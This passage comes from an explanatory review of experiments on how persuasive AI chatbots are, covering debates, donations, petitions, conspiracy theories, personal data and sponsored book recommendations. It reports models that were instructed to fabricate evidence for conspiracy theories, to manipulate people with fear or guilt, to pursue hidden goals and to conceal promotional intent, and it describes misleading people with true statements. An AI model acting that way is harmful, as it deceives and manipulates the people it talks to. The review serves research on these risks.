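
The researchers then handicapped the AI. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words on average, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In the new condition, software delayed each of the AI's replies by about 92 seconds, and the instructions asked for replies of about 51 words. Models don't keep to word limits very well, so the researchers recalculated the limit daily. For example, if replies had averaged 60 words by the halfway point, the limit for the remainder would be

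(51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words.

With these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

This suggests that the AI isn't much better than a champion debater at choosing its words. It wins by writing more than five times as much without making anyone wait. The handicap changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A campaign would have no reason to handicap its own chatbot, so the tie offers little reassurance about text chats. The tie may matter more for phone calls, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to read aloud and few people would listen to a caller for that long without interrupting.

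### Asking for a donation

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also get people to give money. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with either one of 18 canvassers from the firm or Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

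The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a control group that had talked about something else. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave gave larger amounts. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is well established, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. It is less certain that the AI was more than three times as effective, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence.

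People also part easily with a pound they received minutes ago. The experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could persuade the participants to set up a monthly payment from their own bank account or change their vote.

### What typed chats between strangers can't show

All four experiments used typed conversations, a format that suits the AI. Canvassers are used to meeting people in person, and they couldn't paste in prepared text or start writing while the other person was replying. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that rapport and a speaker's standing may matter more face to face. But they also cite experiments in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, so canvassers might not outperform the AI even in person.

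The persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. A friend or family doctor starts with trust that a canvasser or chatbot lacks, and the results don't show whether AI could persuade people better than someone they already trust. Experienced salespeople and negotiators might also do better than debaters, who train mainly to win arguments in front of judges.

The researchers paid volunteers about £12 an hour and excluded from the analysis those who failed a check that they were engaging with the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues say that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. No one argued the other side, as an opponent's chatbot might in a real election.

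### How the models compare

Some companies' models are more persuasive than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The chatbots argued about raising the American minimum wage to $15 an hour and about letting illegal immigrants qualify for the lower college fees for state residents.

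Chen and colleagues counted how many people took the chatbot's side, so their figures aren't comparable with the average shifts in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Under their measure, someone who moves from "neutral" to "agree" counts in full, while someone who moves from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" doesn't count at all. The table shows the effects in percentage points from the November 2025 experiment. Half the chatbots were told simply to persuade, and half were told to persuade with information.

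| Model | Overall | Simply persuade | Use information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude was the most persuasive model overall and Grok the least, and the order was similar in an experiment with mostly older models three months earlier. But the ranking depends on the instructions the models are given. GPT-5 did as well as Claude at its best when it could choose its own approach, but its effect fell by almost half when it had to rely on information. When GPT-5 could choose, it often suggested an action, such as phoning a state representative, and those conversations tended to produce larger shifts. The suggestions may not have caused the larger shifts, because GPT-5 may have made them mostly to people who were already changing their minds.

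The overall figures are also imprecise, with standard errors of 3 to 5 points. On the minimum wage alone, where the standard errors are about 1.4 points, Claude's lead over Grok is clear (16.7 against 10.7), but its lead over GPT-5 (14.5) could be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues used several newer models and also found a Claude model, Opus 4.6, the most persuasive.

All the models were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal position. Claude's effect was 26.2 points in that direction and 11.8 in the other. The difference could come from the models, the two issues, the kind of people who take online surveys, or a greater willingness among the conservatives in the sample to reconsider.

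The August experiment also compared chatbots with a real campaign video about immigration. Net of the control group, the video persuaded 13.5% of viewers and the chatbots persuaded 20.3%. On the minimum wage, the figures were 5.9% and 13.6%, but the researchers adapted the 5.9% figure from an earlier study because a technical fault had replaced the video with a blank page. These comparisons are per person and do not account for time or for how many people a campaign can reach. The chatbots typically wrote about 600 words to each participant, while the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds.

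### What is left months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants back. Of the people in the three political experiments, 2,782 answered the same questions again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The people from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

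Other studies found slower fading, but over shorter periods. Rand (2025), in the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, reports that about a third of the initial effect on American voters remained more than a month later. The conspiracy trial found no fading after two months. The subject may explain part of the difference. Someone who has stopped believing in a conspiracy theory may never hear another argument for it, while someone who has changed their mind about a tax will soon meet people who disagree. This is a guess, because no study has followed both kinds of belief for the same length of time.

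Fading matters less when people make their decision soon after the conversation. A conversation on the eve of an election could have close to its full effect, while one held the previous winter would have lost most of it. Few campaigns would also stop at one conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it, because each participant normally discussed a given proposal only once.

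### Are participants just being polite?

Participants who rate a policy, read arguments for it for 15 minutes and then rate it again can easily guess what the researchers are looking for. Some may move their answer a few points to be helpful, or because it seems rude not to. Psychologists call this a demand effect, and it would make every figure in these experiments too large.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness can't explain an effect that is still present months later, when people have little reason to remember which answer would please anyone. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but it does little to explain the 11 points that disappeared, which could have been a real change of mind that wore off or polite answers that people later stopped giving.

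Politeness is less likely to have distorted the comparison between AI and human persuaders. Both groups had the same reasons to be polite and didn't know which kind of partner they had, so politeness should have raised both results by a similar amount. It might still have favoured the AI somewhat, if the AI's long messages made the desired answer more obvious. The donations are also less likely to reflect a wish to please the researchers, because they cost participants real money, though never more than a pound.

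## What makes AI systems persuasive, and does it depend on telling the truth?

Chatbots seem to persuade people mainly by giving them many factual claims for one side. The claims don't have to be true, since hardly anyone checks them in the middle of a conversation. In the largest study so far, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But chatbots don't always need false claims to persuade. When researchers told a chatbot to use only accurate arguments, it stayed about as good at talking people out of conspiracy theories and became much worse at talking people into them.

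### Size, training, instructions and personal data

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. It involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers varied the model's size, its post-training, its instructions and the information it had about the user. The table shows how many points each change added on a 0 to 100 scale, and the effect before the change.

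| Change | Points added | Starting effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in general training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several drafts (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several drafts (commercial models) | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
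| Personal data about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The researchers measured a model's size by the computation that went into its first, general stage of training. The gain follows a logarithm:

points gained ≈ 1.59 × log₁₀(new computation ÷ old computation).

A hundredfold increase would therefore add about 3.2 points. By the same formula, it would take about 160 times the computation to match the 3.5-point difference between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which differ only in their post-training. The relationship is clear among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in a uniform way, but size made no reliable difference among commercial models. Companies post-train their commercial models in different ways and don't disclose the details, so outsiders can't tell which part of that training made a model more persuasive.

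Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two kinds of post-training of their own. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment produced no significant gain. For the second method, they used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change the user's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People can run models of that size on a laptop, so a group that wanted a persuasive chatbot wouldn't need a large company's model or have to get round its safeguards. The method did less for commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to make much difference.

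The researchers drew on theories of what persuades people to write the instructions. Some chatbots had to tell stories, cite what similar people think, or connect the policy to the user's moral values. Others had to practise deep canvassing, drawing out the user's views at length before arguing. Other instructions were to use a style modelled on parliamentary debates, to choose freely among all the techniques, or simply to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction to be persuasive. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the bare instruction.

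That counts somewhat against theories that people judge political facts by whether they suit their own side. But stories and careful listening may still work well for human canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may find software less empathetic, which would make those techniques less effective when software uses them. The results also concern stated opinions, and getting people to act may work differently.

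### More claims, less accuracy

To find out why some chatbots did better, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out every checkable claim in the conversations, 466,769 in all. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across everything the researchers varied, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness.

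Another version of GPT-4o, with access to web search, then scored each claim for accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores correlated fairly well with those of two professional fact-checkers (0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but the share was lower under the conditions that persuaded best. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was instructed to use information and 78% under other instructions. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version.

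The researchers also estimated how persuasive AI could be if someone combined the best model, training, instructions and personal data. The effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who had started out opposed, it was 26.1 points. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6 across all conditions, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

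False claims might persuade better than true ones, since a chatbot can invent the ideal statistic for its argument. Or they might be a by-product of the chatbot making so many claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that models run out of reliable facts and start producing weaker material. For example, the dental clinic's assistant could probably give Tom five good reasons for a check-up, but twenty-five good reasons may not exist.

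The evidence favours the by-product explanation, though one of the tests was weak. Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to test well whether lying persuades. The comparison across all conditions is more informative. For a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations also made them about 5 percentage points more accurate without changing how persuasive they were.

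### Is it really the facts?

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models' instructions, but not the number of claims the models made. Telling a model to use information probably also changes other features of its replies, such as their length and how authoritative they sound. Any of these could explain the link between the number of claims and persuasion.

UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) lists several possible reasons why GPT-4 was more persuasive than human persuaders in a study. GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader and used more long words. It agreed with participants more often and exchanged more pleasantries, and participants found its conversations more pleasant. It also gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands to someone considering the diet. The human persuaders were better at asking questions.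 Because these differences occurred together, the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

The experiment that slowed and shortened the AI's replies until its lead over champion debaters disappeared doesn't settle this either, because a chatbot limited to 51 words per reply can include fewer facts but also loses any persuasive effect of length itself.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, came closer to separating content from tone. They had 304 Americans judge 24 statements each, half of them factual claims and half opinions, before and after reading a short AI reply. A reply with little detail gave one source and one fact. A detailed one gave at least two sources, two facts and two statistics. The researchers also wrote each reply in three tones: hedged ("I'm not sure"), plain, and emphatic ("undoubtedly"). They measured how far a person's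 rating moved towards the AI's position:

shift = a × (rating after − rating before),

where a is 1 if the AI supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it. If the AI calls a claim false and a reader's rating of it falls from 60 to 45, the shift is −1 × (45 − 60) = 15 points.

More detail increased the shift by about 3.7 points. Of the three tones, the plain one moved people most (15.6 points), followed by the emphatic (13.2) and the hedged (10.6). Detail and a plain tone also made people more likely to change sides, but an emphatic tone had no clear effect on that. So sounding certain doesn't make a chatbot much more persuasive. The detailed replies were presumably longer too, so length rather than the facts may explain some of their added effect.

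In the factual half of the experiment, the AI was always right, and participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 80%. Being easily persuaded by details helps people when the details are correct. But the participants were unusually well disposed towards AI, since 94% reported at least moderate trust in it and 85% had a university degree, so other people might have been persuaded less.

### What personal data add

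Personal data added little to AI's persuasive power in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, although many people had expected it to be the main source. Using it added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, an increase of about 5%. The researchers tried three methods, from telling the model what the user thought and why to training on users' age, politics, education and other details, and none added more than a point.

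This figure measures what a profile adds to a chatbot that can already respond to whatever the user types. A voter who says she worries about her mother's care home has told the chatbot more than her age and party would. The chatbot therefore adapted somewhat to users even in the "non-personalised" conversations, which may partly explain why conversation persuaded people more than reading did. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more than that.

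*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger benefit. Its 900 American participants debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, in three timed written rounds, against either GPT-4 or another person. Half the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds of a participant ending up closer to its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who didn't have them. When GPT-4 didn't have them, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the facts than without them, but they had only minutes to work out how to use them.

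The headline figure was that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64% of the time. It comes straight from the odds:

1.81 ÷ (1 + 1.81) = 0.64.

The 64% figure leaves out ties and is not the share of debate opponents GPT-4 persuaded. GPT-4's average advantage over a human opponent was 0.36 points on the five-point scale participants used.

The odds were about 49% higher when GPT-4 had the personal facts than when it didn't (1.81 ÷ 1.22 ≈ 1.49). The original article reported this difference as statistically significant, but in September 2026, Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected result isn't significant (P = 0.07), and the plausible range, from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase, includes a small benefit like the one in the British study. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal data beat human opponents, but not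 that the data were the reason.

Tailoring may also have helped more in these debates because the researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per round, so it couldn't pile up facts. When a persuader has space for only one argument, choosing one that suits the listener could matter more. This is speculation, but an experiment that varied both message length and access to personal data could test it.

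Evidence from written messages is more favourable. In Matz, Teeny and colleagues' *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), ChatGPT wrote adverts and political appeals to match people's personality, ideology or moral values. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, the matched messages were more influential than the unmatched ones. Teeny and Matz later reviewed the field in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026) and proposed sorting studies by the personal data they use, how complex the tailoring is, and how the message reaches people. Sorted this way, the results conflict less than they seem to. For example, a static advert matched to someone's personality and a political chatbot that knows their age and party are both "personalised", but there is little reason to expect them to have the same effect.

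In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, Teeny says that AI has allowed "the industrialization of influence". This is mainly a point about cost, and it holds even if the effects are small, because a campaign will tailor messages to gain half a point if doing so costs almost nothing. None of these experiments tested a system that gets to know someone over weeks.

### People argue back less

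How persuasive an AI system is may depend partly on whether people think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view, but some people believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

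Tomaino traces this to a belief that AI can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, people said that a chatbot has no real opinions or that its position is hard-coded. Arguing with it therefore seemed pointless, and people who don't defend their view are more open to the opposing one. Yet chatbots often give way when users push back.

The effect didn't appear in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, where it made no significant difference whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. People may find it as pointless to argue with an expert as with an AI, which would reconcile the two results. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, participants who believed they faced an AI also moved further towards their opponent. But they may have guessed that it was an AI because the arguments were good, or found it easier to concede to a machine.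 Allowing for these beliefs barely changed the advantage of personalised GPT-4 over human opponents.

When Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments on conspiracy theories, they found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while people who used it often were harder to persuade. Age, religion and political views made no reliable difference.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

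Those four experiments directly tested whether AI persuades better when it argues for the truth. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its likelihood between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against the theory. Automated fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for one nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

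The chatbots had explicit permission to invent evidence in every experiment except the one in which they were told to be accurate. The table shows the average change in belief, in points, and the share of the chatbot's claims for the theory that were false.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
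| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference to GPT-4o, which argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. GPT-5.2, by contrast, usually refused or argued against a theory when told to promote it, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A company can therefore build a capable model that resists such instructions, but the other three companies' models followed them in most conversations.

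One participant was 49% confident that the government controls people's behaviour with chemtrails, chemicals supposedly hidden in the trails of aircraft. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. In a second conversation, another copy of the model explained that the trails are condensation and rebutted the false claims, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

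Few people's beliefs swung that far, but corrections also worked on average. In the first experiment, they lowered belief by 19.2 points from its raised level, to 5.8 points below where it had started. However, the conditions were close to ideal. Participants first read that the AI might have lied to them. The correcting model then rebutted the false claims within minutes, using the full transcript and the first model's secret instructions. Someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to get any of this help.

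### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whereas before they had allowed it to invent evidence. The effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory fell by almost two thirds, while the effect of arguing against one hardly changed.

The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the chatbot no longer argued for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it presented the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those. In the remaining 85% it did argue for the theory, but with 64% of its former effect, or about 7.6 points. Together these roughly reproduce the overall result:

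0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points.

The comparison with the earlier experiments is weaker than it looks, because the researchers recruited the participants separately, and those in the third experiment were about eleven years younger on average. The contrast within the third experiment doesn't have this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to hear one side or the other. In that experiment, the accurate chatbot was more than twice as effective when it argued against conspiracy theories as when it argued for them.

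A chatbot instructed to be accurate could still mislead people without saying anything false. If it were arguing that the moon landings were faked, it could truthfully report that NASA probably erased its original tapes of the first one and leave out the recordings that survive elsewhere. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. Even without the accuracy instruction, most of GPT-4o's claims in favour of the conspiracy theories were accurate. In the most accurate quarter of those conversations, where a fact-checker could find very little to correct, belief still rose by about 11 points.

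### No consistent truth advantage

Costello and colleagues found no consistent evidence of a "truth advantage". Chatbots that were free to invent evidence moved undecided people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it. Gemini was more persuasive when arguing against the theories and Claude was somewhat more persuasive when arguing for them, with no pattern across models. This suggests that people can't rely on their sense of whether an argument is sound.

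The experiments compared whole conversations in which both sides mixed true and false claims, so they don't show that a false claim persuades as well as a true one. With GPT-4o's safeguards removed, even 12% of its claims *against* the theories were false. A higher share of false claims didn't reliably make a model more persuasive. Gemini made them more than twice as often as Claude but raised belief by less. This fits the British finding that inventing facts adds little to persuasion.

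The results also don't cover people who firmly accepted or rejected their theory, because the researchers excluded them. The study therefore didn't test whether a chatbot could persuade someone who was sure the moon landings happened that they were faked. No participant talked to two chatbots with opposite instructions.

Telling the truth did produce more of the largest changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promoting a theory tended to make many people slightly more inclined to believe it, while debunking led a smaller number to drop it almost entirely. Participants nevertheless rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative, and the chatbot that made them as less adversarial. They had chosen theories they half believed, so that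 chatbot was telling them they might be right.

A larger gap appeared when the fourth experiment asked people what they would say in public. Before and after the conversation, they wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they were to share it. Among people who heard the case against their theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. Among those who heard Claude or Grok argue for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, which could be chance, even though their private belief had risen by more than 20 points on the scale. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about claims that could embarrass them. Nobody published anything, because the researchers didn't want to spread conspiracy theories.

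## Can AI systems change what people do?

A few minutes of chat with an AI system can get people to sign a real petition, give away part of a bonus or pick a different book. Researchers know much less about actions that are more demanding or have to be repeated, such as exercising every week. They have also found that the instructions that make a chatbot best at changing opinions don't make it best at getting people to act, so experiments on opinions are a poor guide to which systems will change behaviour.

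### Real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK that counted petition signatures as well as asking for opinions. The experiments randomly assigned each person one of eight petitions from real organisations, such as Compassion in World Farming's petition about the suffering of mother pigs. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes with a model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

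Signing took a little effort because participants had to go to the petition page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation. They could drop out at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, in March 2026, they raised it by 19.7 points, from about 21% to about 40%, according to *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026). The second experiment used some newer models, some different petitions and instructions written to prompt action, any of which could have contributed to the larger effect.

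The effects on money and effort were smaller. In the first experiment, the conversation led participants to give the organisation an extra 8 pence out of a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. The least convincing result came from the only task that required sustained effort, in which participants could raise up to £3 for the organisation by clicking on the screen 100 times. The conversation added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect is not statistically significant when the petition on child poverty is excluded.

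Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions, including some with face-to-face canvassers, and found that their own effects were similar or larger. But their control group talked about something unrelated, so a good leaflet might have produced part of the increase too.

### The best arguments didn't get the most signatures

In two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, how much a chatbot raised support for a petition had little relation to how much it increased signing. If people act because they have changed their minds, the two effects should have risen together. The researchers compared them across 15 versions in the first experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of instructions, and across eight persuasion strategies in the second. On a scale where 0 means the effects were unrelated and 1 means they rose in perfect step, the correlation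 was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second.

Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, but neither is precise. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, where r is the correlation and n is the number of versions, is

tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3)).

It gives a range from −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The correlations alone therefore can't rule out a fairly strong link.

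The results on information are more convincing. Earlier work found that chatbots change opinions best when they supply many facts, and the first experiment confirmed this. Instructions to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other instructions. But they raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the mix. In the second experiment, the information strategy was among the best of the eight at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures.

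Participants' own reports fit this pattern. Versions from which people said they learned more also changed their attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. Self-reported learning had no detectable relationship with signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

Giving people facts still worked, since even the worst strategy raised signing by 16.2 points, but it had no advantage over the alternatives. Helping people make a concrete plan raised signing by 21.2 points. A dental clinic's assistant using this strategy would ask Tom which day he will ring and what he'll do if the line is busy. Leading people through a series of small commitments, from agreeing with a value to promising to act, raised signing by 20.6 points. The most effective instruction, which raised it by 23.7 points, described all the strategies and let the model choose among them.

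The gap between best and worst was only 7.5 points, so the choice of strategy mattered much less than having the conversation at all.

All these comparisons are between versions of a chatbot, so they don't rule out that a person whose mind has changed is more likely to sign than one whose mind hasn't.

### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, and they increased signing mostly among people who did. Supporters had less room to move up the attitude scale, but a check by the researchers suggests this doesn't explain the difference.

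This helps explain the results on information. Someone who has never thought about facial recognition may need facts before forming a view, while someone who already opposes it but has not acted needs a reason to act now. Political scientists call shaping views persuasion and prompting action mobilisation, and campaigns have long treated them separately.

An experiment that measures only opinions will miss much of what a chatbot can do for a campaign. If a chatbot gets a thousand people who already agree with a candidate to volunteer, their ratings of the candidate may not change. Beliefs can also change with little effect on behaviour. When Costello and colleagues had chatbots argue for conspiracy theories, people believed the theories more, but the posts they wrote about them changed little.

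The result for supporters is only exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't committed in advance to testing it. It also comes from petitions for causes that many people find easy to like, such as protecting trees or caring for disabled children.

### Policies, investments and supplements

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues tested whether AI changes behaviour in politics, finance and health. It compared one-sided information cards with conversations in which Gemini 3 Pro pursued a hidden goal, with or without instructions to manipulate.

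In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in Britain) between a steady fund and a risky one, and the model argued for one of the two. They then chose whether to invest a small bonus in the same way or keep it safe. They could also ask to discuss their strategy with a financial adviser. In the health task, they chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger and one safer. They could then give up part of their bonus for a trial supply or ask to see a health adviser. Participants learned only afterwards that the funds and supplements were fictitious.

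The table shows the percentage of each group who did each thing, calculated from the counts Akbulut and colleagues published. The rows on changing sides include only people who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

| Outcome | AI told to manipulate | AI given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49 | 46 | 31 |
| Policy: signed the petition | 40 | 39 | 34 |
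| Policy: donated | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Finance: changed sides | 65 | 62 | 35 |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 62 | 60 | 52 |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Health: changed sides | 55 | 41 | 46 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21 | 21 | 20 |

The AI changed behaviour less than it changed beliefs. In finance, it got almost twice as many people to switch funds as the cards did, but raised the share who invested their bonus by only 8 to 10 percentage points. In politics, it raised the share who signed by 5 to 7 percentage points. The differences in donations, requests for advisers and supplement purchases could all be due to chance.

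These effects on signing are smaller than those in the British petition experiments, as we would expect if reading one-sided material already moves people. Some of the increase also follows directly from the change in beliefs. Participants saw a petition that matched their final opinion, so the more people the model persuaded, the more participants saw the petition supporting the position it argued for.

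The AI's poor results in health may have at least two causes. The health cards took the form of reviews by other users and were unusually effective, so they were harder to beat. Participants also found the model less helpful and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects, perhaps because its safeguards kept it close to the information in its instructions. Neither suggests that people are naturally harder to influence about their health.

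Indian participants also differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more likely to sign up or pay for something, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. But these comparisons pool the groups within each country, so they don't show that AI had a larger effect on Indian participants.

### More manipulation, about the same success

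Akbulut and colleagues measured how often the model used manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from its effect on people (efficacy), so their results can show whether the tactics work. If the model's effectiveness came from tactics such as appeals to fear, it should have been much more effective when instructed to use them. On policy topics, those instructions more than tripled the share of replies with a manipulative cue, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two AI groups.

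There were exceptions in finance and health. The instructions to manipulate strengthened existing preferences more often in finance (49% against 42%) and clearly increased the share of people who changed sides in health (55% against 41%). The researchers didn't count manipulative cues in these conversations, so it isn't known whether the tactics were responsible. The instructions made no detectable difference to what people did in any of the three domains.

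In the policy conversations, people changed their beliefs less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. None of the tactics studied was significantly associated with behaviour.

The researchers didn't randomly assign the tactics, so the results don't show that fear and guilt backfire. A model may use guilt because the person is already resisting. The counts are also partly unreliable, because the language model that identified the tactics agreed with human raters in only 57% of a set of difficult cases, though it did far better on clear ones.

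Even so, a company that trains its model to stop appealing to fear can't assume that the model will be less influential. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's own summary of the study, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google DeepMind still builds on these tests when it checks its models against a risk threshold for harmful manipulation.

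### Choosing a book, or a sofa

Shopping is a good test of influence on behaviour because researchers can count purchases. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, knowing they would receive the one they chose. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, close to the 20% expected by chance. The share was slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that simply listed the sponsored books first. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote those books, the share rose to 61.2%.

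Warning people and labelling the books "Sponsored" lowered that share to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the model to hide its intentions lowered it further, to 40.7%, presumably because a model hiding its intentions has to promote less forcefully. Few people noticed the steering. Of those who talked with the openly promotional chatbot, 22% reported any bias, compared with 15% of those who talked with the subtle one.

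Participants could then swap their book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues infer from this that the people the chatbot persuaded were really convinced. But most participants preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, and people who care little about a choice are easy to steer. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups.

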